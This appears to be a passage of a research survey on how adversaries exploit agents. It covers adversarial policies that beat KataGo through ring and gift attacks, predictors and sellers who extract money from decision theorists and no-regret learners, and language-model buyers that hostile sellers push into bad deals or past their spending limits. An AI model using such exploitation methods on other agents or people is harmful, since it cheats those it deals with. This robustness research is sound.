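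Local best response would give a better bound for a language model, but it requires the model's action probabilities for every hand the model could hold, not just the one it has. Lisý and Bowling estimate that a probe with one bet size takes up to 1,327 times as much computation as ordinary play. The 5,000 hands with GPT-5.4 cost \$1,915, so probing it over as many hands could cost about \$2.5 million. Probing GPT-5.4 Nano, the cheapest model in the benchmark, could cost about \$4,300. Both costs would be several times higher if the model's answers varied and the researchers had to repeat each question to estimate the probabilities.

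## Adversarial policies against superhuman Go programs

Language models are still weak poker players, but adversaries can also beat programs far better than any human. The best-studied cases come from Go, where two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid and try to control more of the board. Go has no hidden information or chance, which makes the exploitability score used in poker almost useless for Go programs.

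### Why the poker score says little

As in chess, a strong Go program with one fatal weakness can get the same exploitability score as a program that resigns every game. White gets bonus points for moving second, usually including a half point that rules out draws, so one color must have a strategy that wins whatever the opponent does. Even with that color, a program that always plays the same way loses every game to a best response if any series of moves beats it. Varying its moves at random may not help much, because the program still has to avoid a losing mistake for more than a hundred moves.

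Nobody can calculate perfect play on a full board, so every existing program almost certainly has flaws. *Analysing KataGo* (Husna and Müller, 2024) compares a leading program with perfect play on endgame puzzles small enough for an exact solver.

Timbers and colleagues suggested a more useful measure, the amount of training an attacker needs. An attacker that needs a thousand times the computing power used to train the program is not much of a threat, but one that needs a tenth of it is.

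### Training against a frozen copy

KataGo is the strongest publicly available Go program. Its neural network takes a position and outputs a probability for each possible next move and an estimate of the chance of winning. The program uses these outputs to explore possible continuations before choosing a move. The number of positions it examines, called visits, measures its search effort. KataGo learned by playing against itself. With 4,096 visits, its 2022 network was already much stronger than the best humans.

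In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023, first released in 2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a second program solely to beat KataGo. This adversary could run KataGo's network on any position but could not see its weights. KataGo's weights stayed fixed, so it did not learn from its losses.

The researchers trained the adversary using KataGo's method with a few changes. The adversary played against a frozen copy of KataGo, the victim, instead of itself. It learned only from its own moves, since the goal was to beat KataGo rather than imitate it. When it searched ahead, it used the victim's network to predict the victim's replies. The researchers started with early, weak versions of KataGo so that the adversary would have some wins to learn from. Whenever it won often enough, they switched to a later version or let the victim search more.

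The first adversary won by leading KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. It won 99.9 per cent of games against KataGo playing without search, after training with 0.13 per cent of the compute used to train KataGo. Wang and colleagues then patched KataGo so that it could not pass while passing could still affect the result. The adversary lost all 1,000 games against the patched program, so the researchers trained another.

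### The captured ring

Stones of one color that touch along the grid lines form a group. A group stays on the board as long as at least one empty point touches it. When the opponent fills the last of these points, the whole group comes off.

The second adversary starts by leaving a small, weak group in an area that KataGo is likely to take over. KataGo surrounds the group with a connected ring of stones. The adversary then surrounds the ring from the outside, trapping it between stones on both sides, and the empty points next to it are filled one by one. KataGo could save the ring by capturing the few stones inside, but it plays elsewhere. The adversary fills the last point, captures the ring and wins.

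For most of the game, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at more than 99 per cent. The estimate often collapses only one move before the adversary captures the ring.

This cyclic attack won 97.3 per cent of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits per move. KataGo still lost 82 per cent of 50 games with a million visits, and 72 per cent of another 50 with ten million, which takes more than an hour per move on a powerful home computer. Giving the adversary more than about 600 visits didn't improve its results.

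The adversary loses even to amateurs, yet it beats KataGo, which beats professionals. Wang and colleagues were looking for this pattern, because an adversary that beat everyone might simply be a better player than KataGo. Since this one is a weak player, its wins must come from a weakness in KataGo.

Other programs share the weakness. Without further training, the adversary won 6.1 per cent of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5 per cent against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. These rates are low, but the adversary was using KataGo's network to predict its opponents' moves, and a player this weak should not have won any games.

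Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the research team, learned the attack by studying the adversary's games. Playing without computer help on a public server, he won more than 90 per cent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would beat practically anyone. Other people later used ring attacks against several more programs. *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, a discussion on a Go forum, mentions a report of success by a player ranked fifth kyu, a middling amateur level.

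People had played against KataGo and studied its analysis since 2019, but Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had used the attack before. Years of ordinary games had not exposed the weakness, much as an opponent who plays rock, paper and scissors equally often never exposes a player who throws rock too often.

### Defense by training on known positions

In December 2022 KataGo's developer, David Wu, set 0.08 per cent of the program's practice games to start from positions in which a ring attack was already under way. The share later grew to a few tenths of a per cent. By May 2023 the original adversary won none of 50 games against KataGo, even when KataGo used only 32 visits per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the new networks, and it won 47 per cent of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, still by capturing rings.

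Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defense after it had run for longer. They report that it cut the original attack's win rate to 0 per cent, but that a retrained version of the attack won 92 per cent of games using 8 per cent as much computation as the defense. Win rates depend on how much the victim searches. Against the December 2023 network, one retrained attacker won 65 per cent of games when the victim used 4,096 visits and 27 per cent when it used 65,536.

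The researchers also found an attack that doesn't involve rings, called the gift attack. The adversary sets up a position in which KataGo gives away two stones for no good reason. KataGo then needs to capture one stone back, but the rule against recreating an earlier board position forbids the recapture. The delay lets the adversary rescue a group that had seemed lost. This attack won 91 per cent of games against the December 2023 network at 512 visits, about eight times as much search as that network needs to be superhuman. The blunder is odd because the network's inputs include a list of the moves this rule forbids.

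In February 2024 Wu added positions from both new attacks to KataGo's training. By May 2024 the ring attacker's win rate at 4,096 visits had fallen from 65 per cent to 3 per cent, and the gift attack won none of 200 games at 512 visits. Tseng and colleagues then trained another attacker, which makes a larger, longer ring. It won 75 per cent of games against the May 2024 network at 4,096 visits and 56 per cent at 65,536.

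### Nine rounds of attack and defense

KataGo's developer could only add attacks that someone had already found. Tseng and colleagues tried to anticipate new attacks by automating the process. They trained KataGo against the original adversary, then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo, and repeated this for nine rounds. In each defensive round, KataGo played 18 per cent of its games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself, to preserve its general strength.

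Given enough search, the final defended version of KataGo consistently beat the attackers from all the earlier rounds. But the attacker from the ninth round, which it hadn't trained against, won 59 per cent of games at 4,096 visits and 42 per cent at 65,536.

A separately trained attacker won 81 per cent of games at 512 visits, using less than 5 per cent of the defended program's compute. It had no access to the versions of KataGo from earlier rounds and started from an early adversary that had not yet learned to capture rings, but it still learned a ring attack. The attacker builds a ring with several weak joints and threatens to cut one. KataGo protects the joint by filling it in, which uses up the ring's last empty point. KataGo could have captured any of several attacking stones instead.

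The nine rounds made the program harder to exploit. The low-compute attacker won only 4 per cent of games at 4,096 visits, and further training had stopped improving the attacker. The defended program was slightly weaker in ordinary play, losing 66 per cent of games to the undefended 2022 network at that setting.

Over the nine rounds, training the attackers took 5,114 GPU-days (a GPU-day is one V100 graphics processor running for a day), while training the defenses took 282. Learning to stop a known attack therefore took about one-eighteenth as much computing as finding a new one, but a defender has to stop every attack because a single working one is enough to beat it.

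### A different network

All the vulnerable programs seemed to use convolutional neural networks, which process the board by combining information from small neighborhoods. KataGo's developer had suggested that such a network might learn a local rule for whether a group is safe, which fails for large rings. Tseng and colleagues tested this by training a Go program with a vision transformer, which can compare distant parts of the board directly. With enough search, the program was about as strong as the best humans, and it won two of three games against professionals.

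The original ring attacker, which had trained only against KataGo, won 2.5 per cent of its games against the transformer at 512 visits. After retraining, it won 78 per cent at 65,536 visits. Pelrine also beat the transformer at that setting, and found it the easiest of the new victims.

The weakness appeared even on an 11-by-11 board. In one position that Black should win, the transformer gave White a 79.9 per cent chance of winning at 512 visits. When the researchers changed one stone to break the ring, the estimate correctly fell to 1.7 per cent. A small board is easier to take in as a whole, so board size alone can't explain the mistake.

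Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play caused the flaw. A program that practices only against itself rarely meets an opponent who builds such a ring, so it can keep a wrong rule about rings without losing games. Both programs learned by self-play, but the experiment can't distinguish this explanation from a more general problem with neural networks.

### KataGo since May 2024

Nobody appears to have published a test of these attacks on a KataGo network newer than May 2024, so it isn't known how well the networks of 2025 and 2026 resist them. In 2026 KataGo released networks based on transformers. *Transformers are here*, an announcement by the Go analysis service AI Sensei, reports stronger analysis and fewer misreadings in complicated fights, but doesn't mention ring attacks.

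The 2024 experiment is a reason not to assume that the change of network solved the problem, but it is only a rough guide. The experimental transformer had about 1.4 per cent as much training as KataGo's May 2024 network and none of its practice with ring positions. Tseng and colleagues also cite a 2024 program that combined the two types of network. It handled ring positions better than a similar convolutional program but was still vulnerable.

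A well-publicized match in July 2026 provides little evidence about KataGo's exploitability. The Korean journalist 강 (2026) reported in *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승* that Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo two games to one. Shin had a two-stone head start and much more time. *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), in the Chinese newspaper 羊城晚报, put the head start at about 17 points and described how Shin won the second game by protecting that lead, avoiding complicated fights and playing the endgame accurately.

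That is ordinary good Go. Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026) explains that the handicap was necessary because humans can no longer compete with the best programs without one. Pelrine had used the ring attack to beat an earlier version of KataGo after giving it a nine-stone handicap.

### Three measures of robustness

Tseng and colleagues propose three measures of how hard a program is to exploit.

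The first compares the program's blunders with what a person would do. A hypothetical observer who knows everything about the game can hand any of the program's decisions to a human of ordinary skill, who doesn't know what will happen next or why the observer has asked. If the human would consistently and deliberately get a much better result at those points, the program is not human-robust. The observer chooses when the human steps in because the human would otherwise have to predict the program's mistakes.

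None of the programs passes even the easiest version of this test. An amateur would capture the stones inside the ring in a ring attack and keep the two stones in the gift attack. KataGo lost repeatedly to various ring attacks, though the differences between them hardly matter to a human defender.

The second measure is the computing cost of training an attacker. For a program π and a tolerated share of wins p, it is

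C(π, p) = the smallest training cost of any opponent that beats π in at least a share 1 − p of games,

where the opponent may use no more computing power per move than π does. Dividing by the cost of training π gives a relative cost. At p = 0.5 this can't exceed 1, because an attacker could spend the same amount to train an equally strong program and win half the games.

These are some of the results, with the attacker's cost as a share of the victim's:

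| Victim | Attack | Victim's visits | Attacker's wins | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, June 2022 | Original ring | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | Retrained ring | 4,096 | 47% | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Retrained ring | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| After nine rounds, January 2024 | Ninth-round ring | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
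| After nine rounds, January 2024 | Ring with weak joints | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Transformer, January 2024 | Retrained ring | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

Wang and colleagues estimated that training the original attack took 14 per cent as much compute as training KataGo, but Tseng and colleagues use a higher estimate of KataGo's training compute.

Relative to the compute used to train KataGo, the attack took about as much compute in May 2024 as in June 2022. But KataGo's own training compute had nearly doubled in the meantime, so the attack took about 65 per cent more compute in absolute terms, and it won less often. This suggests that KataGo's defense had some effect. The transformer's relative figure of 467 per cent mostly reflects how little training it had, so it is weak evidence that the transformer is secure.

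The compute needed for an attack also depends on whether the attacker can build on earlier work. The table counts all the training behind each attacker, including any earlier attacker that the researchers built on. The larger-ring attacker took 3,671 GPU-days in total, but only 293 of those went into adapting an older attacker to the new victim. Someone who already had the older one would have needed 0.7 per cent of KataGo's training compute rather than 9 per cent. Pelrine needed only some game records and practice. He beat the December 2023 network at 4,096 visits on his third attempt with the larger ring.

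Every figure in the table is an upper bound on the minimum resources an attack needs, since someone might find an attack that needs less. A failed attack, as with the poker probes, is only weak evidence that an agent is safe. The original ring attacker made almost no progress for a few hundred GPU-days and then improved abruptly, so a researcher who had stopped early would have concluded that KataGo was much safer than it was.

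The third measure is how quickly results against the attacker improve when the victim searches more before each move. Tseng and colleagues compare this with how quickly the victim improves against a copy of itself whose search stays fixed. If extra search helps much less against the attacker, the victim isn't good at correcting this kind of mistake by searching more. None of the defended programs is strongly robust by this standard, because extra search helps each one less against its best attacker than against the copy.

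Some attacks fail when the victim searches more. The gift attack's win rate drops sharply above 1,024 visits, and Pelrine could copy it only against a victim that hardly searched. He suggests this is because the gift always hurts the victim within a few moves. For the attack to work, the victim has to examine the gift closely enough to choose it but not closely enough to see what comes next, which is less likely as search increases. In a ring attack, the fatal mistake can come almost any number of moves before the capture, so an attacker can delay the capture beyond the moves the victim will examine.

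### Irrationality or ignorance

KataGo's losses don't reveal inconsistent preferences, because it always prefers winning to losing and chooses moves that its estimates favor. The estimates are wrong because the network hasn't learned when a ring of stones is in danger. On this view, these errors don't make KataGo irrational, and the remedy is to make its estimates more accurate.

Several findings support this view. Training on ring positions from an attack stops that attack, and changing a single stone can correct the estimate. Wang and colleagues also compared the network's internal activity on positions with and without a ring. They found that the difference was mainly in a few parts of one layer, and that training on ring positions changed the same parts.

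KataGo has all the information it needs, since both players see the whole board and everything about the position follows from rules that KataGo's search already applies. It just hasn't worked out what follows, like someone who hasn't calculated a distant digit of π. Such ignorance is excusable when the calculation is too hard, but here it isn't, because an amateur can do the calculation.

KataGo is also overconfident. If it sold bets on its opponent when it estimated its own chance of winning at 99 per cent, a bet paying one dollar would cost one cent. A bettor who had watched the original adversary play could buy these bets and make an average profit of about 96 cents on each. This is closer to the repeated losses that logical induction rules out, in which a simple strategy keeps profiting from the same kind of mistake, than to a Dutch book, because the loss isn't guaranteed and KataGo's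 estimates are much more accurate when it plays itself.

A logical inductor would eventually stop making the mistake, but the frozen KataGo will keep losing in the same way, partly because the test doesn't allow it to learn. Tseng and colleagues suggest relaxing this condition in future work, with a defense that updates the program while attackers are still looking for a weakness.

KataGo's losses after further training are harder to excuse. A person who has seen the trick once can recognize its variations, but KataGo trained against one ring attack after another and still lost to the next. In comments on *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the research for general readers, the writer Gwern Branwen suggested that the new attacks might just delay the disaster so that it lay too many moves ahead for the network to notice. KataGo's developer replied that the attack with weak joints and the one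 on the transformer were still ring attacks, and doubted that the differences between variants mattered much. If that is right, KataGo has failed to learn one general lesson rather than many separate facts.

Both descriptions therefore fit. Each loss comes from a gap in what the network knows, and the losses continue because the way it learns fills one gap but leaves a very similar one open. More training of the same kind may not help, since the transformer became more vulnerable to the original ring attack as it grew stronger through self-play.

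## Adversaries that predict or steer the agent

The program that beat KataGo chose its moves by running KataGo's own network to predict how KataGo would reply. An adversary who can predict an agent's choices can take money even from an agent whose coherent credences and consistent preferences protect it from every ordinary Dutch book and money pump. KataGo's network was frozen, so it couldn't learn from its losses, but learning isn't a complete defense, because an adversary who knows how an agent learns can influence what it learns.

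### Two boxes for a dollar each

*Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes a seller who offers two boxes for \$1 each. The buyer may take one box or neither. The day before, the seller predicted the buyer's choice and put \$3 in each box they expected the buyer not to take. Both sides know these predictions are right 75 per cent of the time. Whichever box the buyer takes therefore has a 25 per cent chance of containing \$3. That makes it worth 75 cents on average, so the buyer loses an average of 25 cents by buying it and nothing by declining.

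Causal decision theory, probably the most popular theory of rational choice among philosophers who study such problems, nevertheless recommends buying. It judges an option by what choosing it would bring about, and ignores what the choice merely indicates. Let K be a possible state of the things that the buyer can no longer affect, such as the contents of the boxes. The value of option X is

U(X) = Σ P(K) · u(X, K),

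where the sum runs over every possible K, P(K) is the buyer's credence in K before choosing, and u(X, K) is the utility of choosing X when K is true. The rival evidential decision theory replaces P(K) with P(K | X), the credence in K given that the buyer chooses X.

Let p₀, p₁ and p₂ be the buyer's credences that the seller predicted no purchase, box 1 and box 2. Box 1 is full unless the seller predicted box 1, so the buyer's credence that it is full is p₀ + p₂. For box 2 it is p₀ + p₁. These two credences add up to 1 + p₀, so at least one is a half or more. A 50% chance of \$3 is worth \$1.50, so whatever the buyer believes about the prediction, at least one box seems worth at least 50 cents more than its price. After paying, the buyer realizes that the seller probably foresaw the choice, and values the box at only 75 cents. A buyer who follows evidential decision theory takes this into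 account beforehand and declines.

So far the buyer loses only on average. To guarantee a loss, the seller makes another offer the day before the sale, after making the prediction, to withhold the boxes for 20 cents. The buyer can't commit to declining the boxes and expects to buy one, losing 25 cents on average. They therefore pay the 20 cents, which they could have kept by refusing both offers.

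The seller seems to have the kind of inside information that Gustafsson's condition rules out. Oesterheld and Conitzer avoid this by having a third party make the prediction, fill the boxes and hand them to the seller. The seller never looks inside, so he knows no more about the contents than the buyer does.

### Tossing a coin

The obvious defense is to be unpredictable. If the buyer chose by tossing a coin, the seller would guess the buyer's choice correctly only half the time, and the buyer would gain 50 cents on average.

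But the seller can profit from any predictability. If the predictions are right 55 per cent of the time, the seller can put \$2.10 in the boxes instead of \$3. At least one box will look worth \$1.05 or more to the buyer, but the one they buy will contain 94.5 cents on average. Most people are at least this predictable. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention an online rock-paper-scissors program that had reportedly played about 2.2 million rounds against people and won 61 per cent more often than it lost.

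Causal decision theory also never gives the buyer a reason to prefer tossing a coin, since a random choice between two boxes can't be worth more than the better box. And the seller can discourage coin tosses by emptying both boxes whenever they see one. The buyer would then lose money by tossing the coin, so they choose without it and are predictable again.

### Whether the test is fair

Defenders of causal decision theory have long had to explain why agents who follow it earn less in some situations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes the best-known case, Newcomb's problem. An agent can take only an opaque box, or take both that box and a transparent one containing \$1,000. A reliable predictor has put \$1 million in the opaque box only if they expected the agent to take that box alone. Causal decision theory recommends taking both boxes because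 their contents are already settled, so agents who follow it usually get just \$1,000. Defenders typically reply that the problem rewards irrationality.

That reply is weaker for the two-box sale. Oesterheld and Conitzer accept that every theory does badly against someone who pays people to follow a different one. But in Newcomb's problem the causal decision theorist only wins less than others do, while in the sale they lose money they could have kept by walking away. The seller also has a good reason to make the offer.

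Gallow, in *Escaping the Cycle*, discusses a case that resembles a money pump. A reliable predictor has filled three boxes according to which one they expect the agent to take:

| Prediction | Box A | Box B | Box C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | \$0 | \$100 | −\$100 |
| B | −\$100 | \$0 | \$100 |
| C | \$100 | −\$100 | \$0 |

If the agent can choose only between A and B, the predictor has probably predicted one of those two, and either way B contains \$100 more than A. Causal decision theory therefore recommends B over A, and by the same reasoning C over B and A over C. The choices are circular even though the agent prefers more money to less. An agent who has taken any box would pay \$60 to swap it for the next one. If the predictor foresaw the swap, the new box is empty and the agent is \$60 poorer.

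Gallow defends the agent by comparing it to a society that overuses a shared resource. If an agent can't bind itself to a plan, a series of individually rational choices can lead it to predictable ruin. Schwarz, in *More troublesome sequential choices*, objects that such outcomes can't arise among people who all care only about the same total, and the agent wants the same total at both stages. Schwarz instead argues that the setup is biased against causal decision theorists, because the predictor leaves them worse boxes. That may show that the agent isn't irrational, but the agent is still exploitable, since whoever sells the swaps collects \$60 each time.

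### Revising the theory

Schwarz's own version of causal decision theory uses the agent's credences at the moment of choice. A buyer who leans toward one box becomes more confident that the other is full, so they can't settle on a box. They can't settle on declining either, because both boxes would then probably be full. Schwarz concludes that the buyer should stay undecided. The buyer then profits on average if the seller can't foresee how the indecision will end. If the seller can, no choice is stable, and Schwarz suggests that either declining is still better or rationality gives no answer.

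Solomon (2025), in *Risk-averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated*, considers a similar problem in which the agent can take a safe \$40 instead of gambling on a box. A causal decision theorist who dislikes risk can take the safe option, for example by treating a chance p of a better outcome as if it were p². In the two-box sale, this buyer would value a one-in-two chance of \$3 at 75 cents, and could decline. But a seller who is right 90 per cent of the time could put \$5 in the boxes. At least one box would then look worth \$1.25 or more, while the one the buyer took would pay only 50 cents on average. To be sure of a sale and a profit with this buyer, the seller needs to be right more than 75 per cent of the time, instead of just over 50.

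Oesterheld and Conitzer consider two other revisions. In one, the agent follows the plan it would have committed to at the start, much like a resolute chooser. The agent then refuses to pay the 20 cents, because refusing both offers is a better plan. This doesn't help when the seller offers only the boxes, since there is no earlier decision at which to make a plan.

In the other revision, the agent considers several sets of credences, including one in which box 1 is probably empty and one in which box 2 is, and judges each option by the set that makes it look worst. Both purchases then look bad, so the agent buys neither box. It still takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem, as causal decision theorists want. But it may refuse both of two opposite bets even when nobody is predicting its choice and one of the bets must be worth taking.

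Switching to evidential decision theory prevents these losses but allows others. In another of Gallow's examples, the agent may take only one of two boxes, L or M. L contains \$100 if the predictor expected the agent to take L, and nothing otherwise. M always contains \$10 more than L. If the predictions are 90 per cent reliable, an evidential decision theorist expects \$90 from L and \$20 from M, so they take L. But if someone told them what was in the boxes, they would take M whatever they heard. They would therefore pay \$60 not to be told, even though they could listen for free and still take L.

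### A buyer with no regrets

An agent that doesn't try to predict its adversary can simply learn from experience which actions pay. The usual measure of how well it does this is regret. Let r(t, i) be what action i would have earned in round t, and let i_t be the action the agent took. Its ordinary regret after T rounds is

max over i of Σ_t [r(t, i) − r(t, i_t)],

which is how much more it would have earned by taking the best single action every time. A learning rule is called no-regret if this total, divided by T, shrinks to zero as T grows, whatever the adversary does.

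Many standard no-regret rules are mean-based, which means they rarely choose an action whose total earnings so far are well below another's. *Selling to a No-Regret Buyer* (Braverman, Mao and colleagues, 2017) describes how a seller can exploit such a rule. Suppose the seller offers an item 1,200 times, and each time it is worth 25 cents to the buyer with probability ½, 50 cents with probability ¼ and \$1 with probability ¼. Its average value is 50 cents, but a seller who charges a fixed price can't average more than 25 cents a round, or \$300 in total.

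The seller instead gives the item away for the first 600 rounds to a buyer who bids \$1, and then charges the full \$1. The buyer keeps a separate record of past results for each of the three values:

- When the item is worth \$1, the buyer keeps bidding, since they never pay more than it is worth.
- When it is worth 50 cents, bidding gained 50 cents a round while the item was free and now loses 50 cents a round. The total stays above zero until the very end, so the buyer keeps bidding.
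- When it is worth 25 cents, bidding gained 25 cents a round and now loses 75 cents. The total reaches zero after 200 more rounds, and the buyer stops.

The seller makes \$200 in those 200 rounds and another \$200 from the half of the last 400 rounds in which the buyer still bids, for a total of \$400. By adding more bidding options and timing the price rises carefully, the seller can make an amount arbitrarily close to the item's full value, \$600 in this example. Even if the buyer never bids more than the item is worth, a seller who lowers prices over time can make \$350.

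The buyer's regret is still low. At a value of 50 cents, for instance, bidding every time earned nothing overall, the same as never bidding. Braverman and colleagues acknowledge that paying more than an item is worth to the buyer looks irrational, but they point out that the buyer can't know whether the high prices are permanent or a temporary anomaly. They also cite evidence that most advertisers' bids on Bing are consistent with no-regret learning.

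They propose a better rule, in which the buyer also compares its results with those it would have got by bidding as if the item were worth less. When the item was worth 50 cents, the buyer would have done better to stop after round 800, as it did when the item was worth 25 cents. If the buyer uses this rule, the seller can't make more per round in the long run than it would by charging the best fixed price.

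### Swap regret

The better rule resembles an older and stricter standard called swap regret. This is how much more the agent would have earned by replacing every use of one action with another, where each action can have a different replacement:

max over π of Σ_t [r(t, π(i_t)) − r(t, i_t)],

where π assigns a replacement to each action. A commuter might have low ordinary regret because no single form of transport would have been faster every day, but high swap regret because cycling would have been faster on the days they drove.

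Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, use the following game to show why the difference matters. Each cell gives the adversary's points and then the learner's, with a small variable payoff in their version set to 0.01:

| | Left | Mid | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 0.01 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

If the adversary had to announce a strategy in advance and the learner gave its best reply, the adversary could average at most zero, which is the game's Stackelberg value. But suppose the two play 1,000 rounds and the learner always picks the action with the highest total payoff so far, choosing Left in a tie.

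The adversary plays Top for 500 rounds, and the learner plays Left and earns 5 points. The adversary then switches to Bottom. After six more rounds Left's total is negative, so the learner moves to Right, whose total is zero. Mid would now earn a point a round, but it would have lost 500 points in the first half and can't catch up in time. The adversary earns 2 points in each of the last 494 rounds, for a total of 988.

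The learner finishes with −1 point. Its best single action would have earned 0, so its ordinary regret is only 1, but its swap regret is 495, almost all of it from playing Right when Mid would have been better. A learner with low swap regret would have moved to Mid, and the adversary would have lost 2 points each round.

Deng and colleagues prove that if a learner's swap regret per round shrinks to zero, an adversary can't average more in the long run than the Stackelberg value, which is the most it could earn by announcing its strategy in advance. In the rounds where the learner plays a given action, that action must be close to the best reply to the adversary's average play over those rounds. The adversary therefore earns about as much in those rounds as it would by announcing that average in advance, which is at most the Stackelberg value. Low ordinary regret gives the same protection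 when the learner has only two actions or the game is zero-sum.

The protection only prevents the adversary from earning more than the Stackelberg value, which is often higher than what the adversary would earn in a Nash equilibrium. Under mild assumptions, an adversary can get arbitrarily close to the Stackelberg value against any no-regret learner.

### Recent limits on steering

In zero-sum games, an adversary can still win a little more than the game's value. *Noise Shapes the Surplus* (Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) gives the example of a goalkeeper who leans toward the side where a penalty taker has kicked most often. Suppose each kick to one side raises the goalkeeper's chance of diving that way by one percentage point, and the kicker scores whenever the goalkeeper dives the wrong way. By alternating sides, the kicker scores 50 per cent of the time on one kick and 51 per cent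 on the next, which adds about five goals in 1,000 kicks. The goalkeeper can reduce this gain by adjusting more slowly over time. With a common schedule for slowing the adjustments, the kicker's extra goals grow only with the square root of the number of kicks, so the gain per kick shrinks toward zero.

Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis prove that, under certain conditions, an adversary can still gain at the square-root rate when the goalkeeper's records contain errors that the adversary never sees. An adversary who repeats one fixed strategy can gain only a limited total.

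Outside zero-sum games, the gain can grow in proportion to the number of rounds, but the best way to steer a learner may be hard to find. *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) proves that unless P equals NP, no efficient method can come within a certain fixed amount per round of the best possible result in every game, even when the adversary knows the learner's rule exactly. The result covers a wide range of mean-based learners. It is little evidence that any particular learner is safe, because it concerns the hardest games. An adversary can also make plenty of money without finding the best strategy, as the seller does by giving the item away and then raising the price, which takes hardly any computation.

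### What the adversary has to know

In these cases, whether an agent can be exploited depends on what its adversary knows. The causal decision theorist makes money from a seller who predicts its choices no better than chance, but loses money to one who predicts them well. The mean-based buyer does reasonably well against a seller who sets a fixed price, but a seller who knows the buyer's learning rule can take nearly everything.

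An adversary may need to know little about the agent. The seller in Braverman and colleagues' main result sets the whole schedule before the first round and never has to observe a bid. The auction works whatever the item is worth to the buyer, so the seller only has to know that the buyer's rule is mean-based. Limiting traders' computing time, as logical induction does, would not stop such a simple scheme.

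Software is especially easy to predict. Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that a seller who knows the source code of a deterministic program can predict it perfectly. In the original two-box sale, the seller could run a copy of the program on the offer, see which box it buys, and put \$3 in the other one, which guarantees that the program loses \$1.

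## Language-model agents that bargain and trade

Few people who want an AI agent's money can run a copy of it beforehand, but anyone who deals with it can haggle. Suppose an agent may pay up to \$50 for a lamp and the seller would accept \$30. Any price in between leaves both sides better off than no deal, and the \$20 gap is the surplus they have to divide. If B is the buyer's limit, C the seller's limit and P the agreed price, the buyer's share of the surplus is

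(B − P) / (B − C).

Suppose an item is worth \$50 to the agent buying it and \$30 to the seller. If the agent pays \$44, it keeps \$6 of the \$20 surplus, a share of 0.3. Researchers usually count a low share as a loss, though it is a loss only relative to what a better bargainer would have got. If the agent pays \$55, it is \$5 worse off than if it had walked away.

### Sellers who beg, insult or refuse

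Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, had language models haggle over 128 products from a set of Amazon price records. The seller was another model, Qwen3-30B, with a secret minimum price that the researchers' software enforced. In some tests they told the seller to beg desperately for more money, to insult and threaten the buyer, or to refuse nearly every offer. One of the buyers was a second copy of Qwen3-30B, which they had trained by trial and error on other products, with its share of the surplus as the reward. The table gives the average share that each buyer kept in completed deals:

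| Buyer | Ordinary seller | Begging | Insulting | Unyielding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B, trained | 0.84 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.13 |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.14 | 0.02 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, thinking | 0.33 | 0.29 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Qwen3-30B, untrained | 0.24 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.00 |

GPT-5.4 kept almost nothing against the unyielding seller and about a seventh of the surplus against the insulting one. Liu and colleagues attribute the general models' results against the begging seller to "artificial empathy", but GPT-5.4 did nearly as badly against the ordinary seller, so most of its shortfall must have another cause. The untrained Qwen3-30B, however, lost more than a third of its share when the seller begged.

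The buyers' opening offers are one likely cause. For one beauty product with a list price of \$70, the buyer's limit was \$56. The untrained model opened at \$50, the seller asked for \$60, and the model jumped to \$56, which left it with none of the surplus. The trained model opened at \$10, rose to \$25 and then \$30, and got the product for \$30. For a time earlier in its training, it had opened so low that sellers walked away.

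Some buyers also offered more than their own limits. The untrained Qwen3-30B did so in 10 per cent of negotiations with the ordinary seller, and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B did so in 16 per cent. GPT-5.4 with high reasoning never did. A penalty during training cut the trained buyer's rate to 0.1 per cent.

### The pull of the opening offer

An agent might bargain badly because it doesn't know what the other side wants. Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* by having two copies of Qwen3-235B negotiate the sale of a car. The contract had ten terms, including price, delivery date, color and warranty, and each side had its own secret weights for them. In some negotiations, they gave one or both sides a ranked summary of the other's priorities. They scored each agent from 0, for a contract no better than walking away, to 1, for its ideal contract.

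Without the summaries, buyers averaged 0.65 and sellers 0.45. When only the seller had a summary, the buyer's average rose to 0.72 and the seller's fell to 0.40. The seller's drop is small enough to be due to chance, but an informed seller should have gained.

The agents had noticed the information, since by the middle of a negotiation the informed buyers identified the seller's main priorities in their written reasoning with about 70 per cent accuracy. But the sellers mostly used what they knew to make concessions. When the two sides wanted different options for terms such as the interior or the warranty, the buyer got its choice in 63 to 91 per cent of cases, and sellers who conceded the model or interior got no noticeably higher price in return. The final price depended strongly on the first price that either side proposed, and only weakly on how much either side cared about money.

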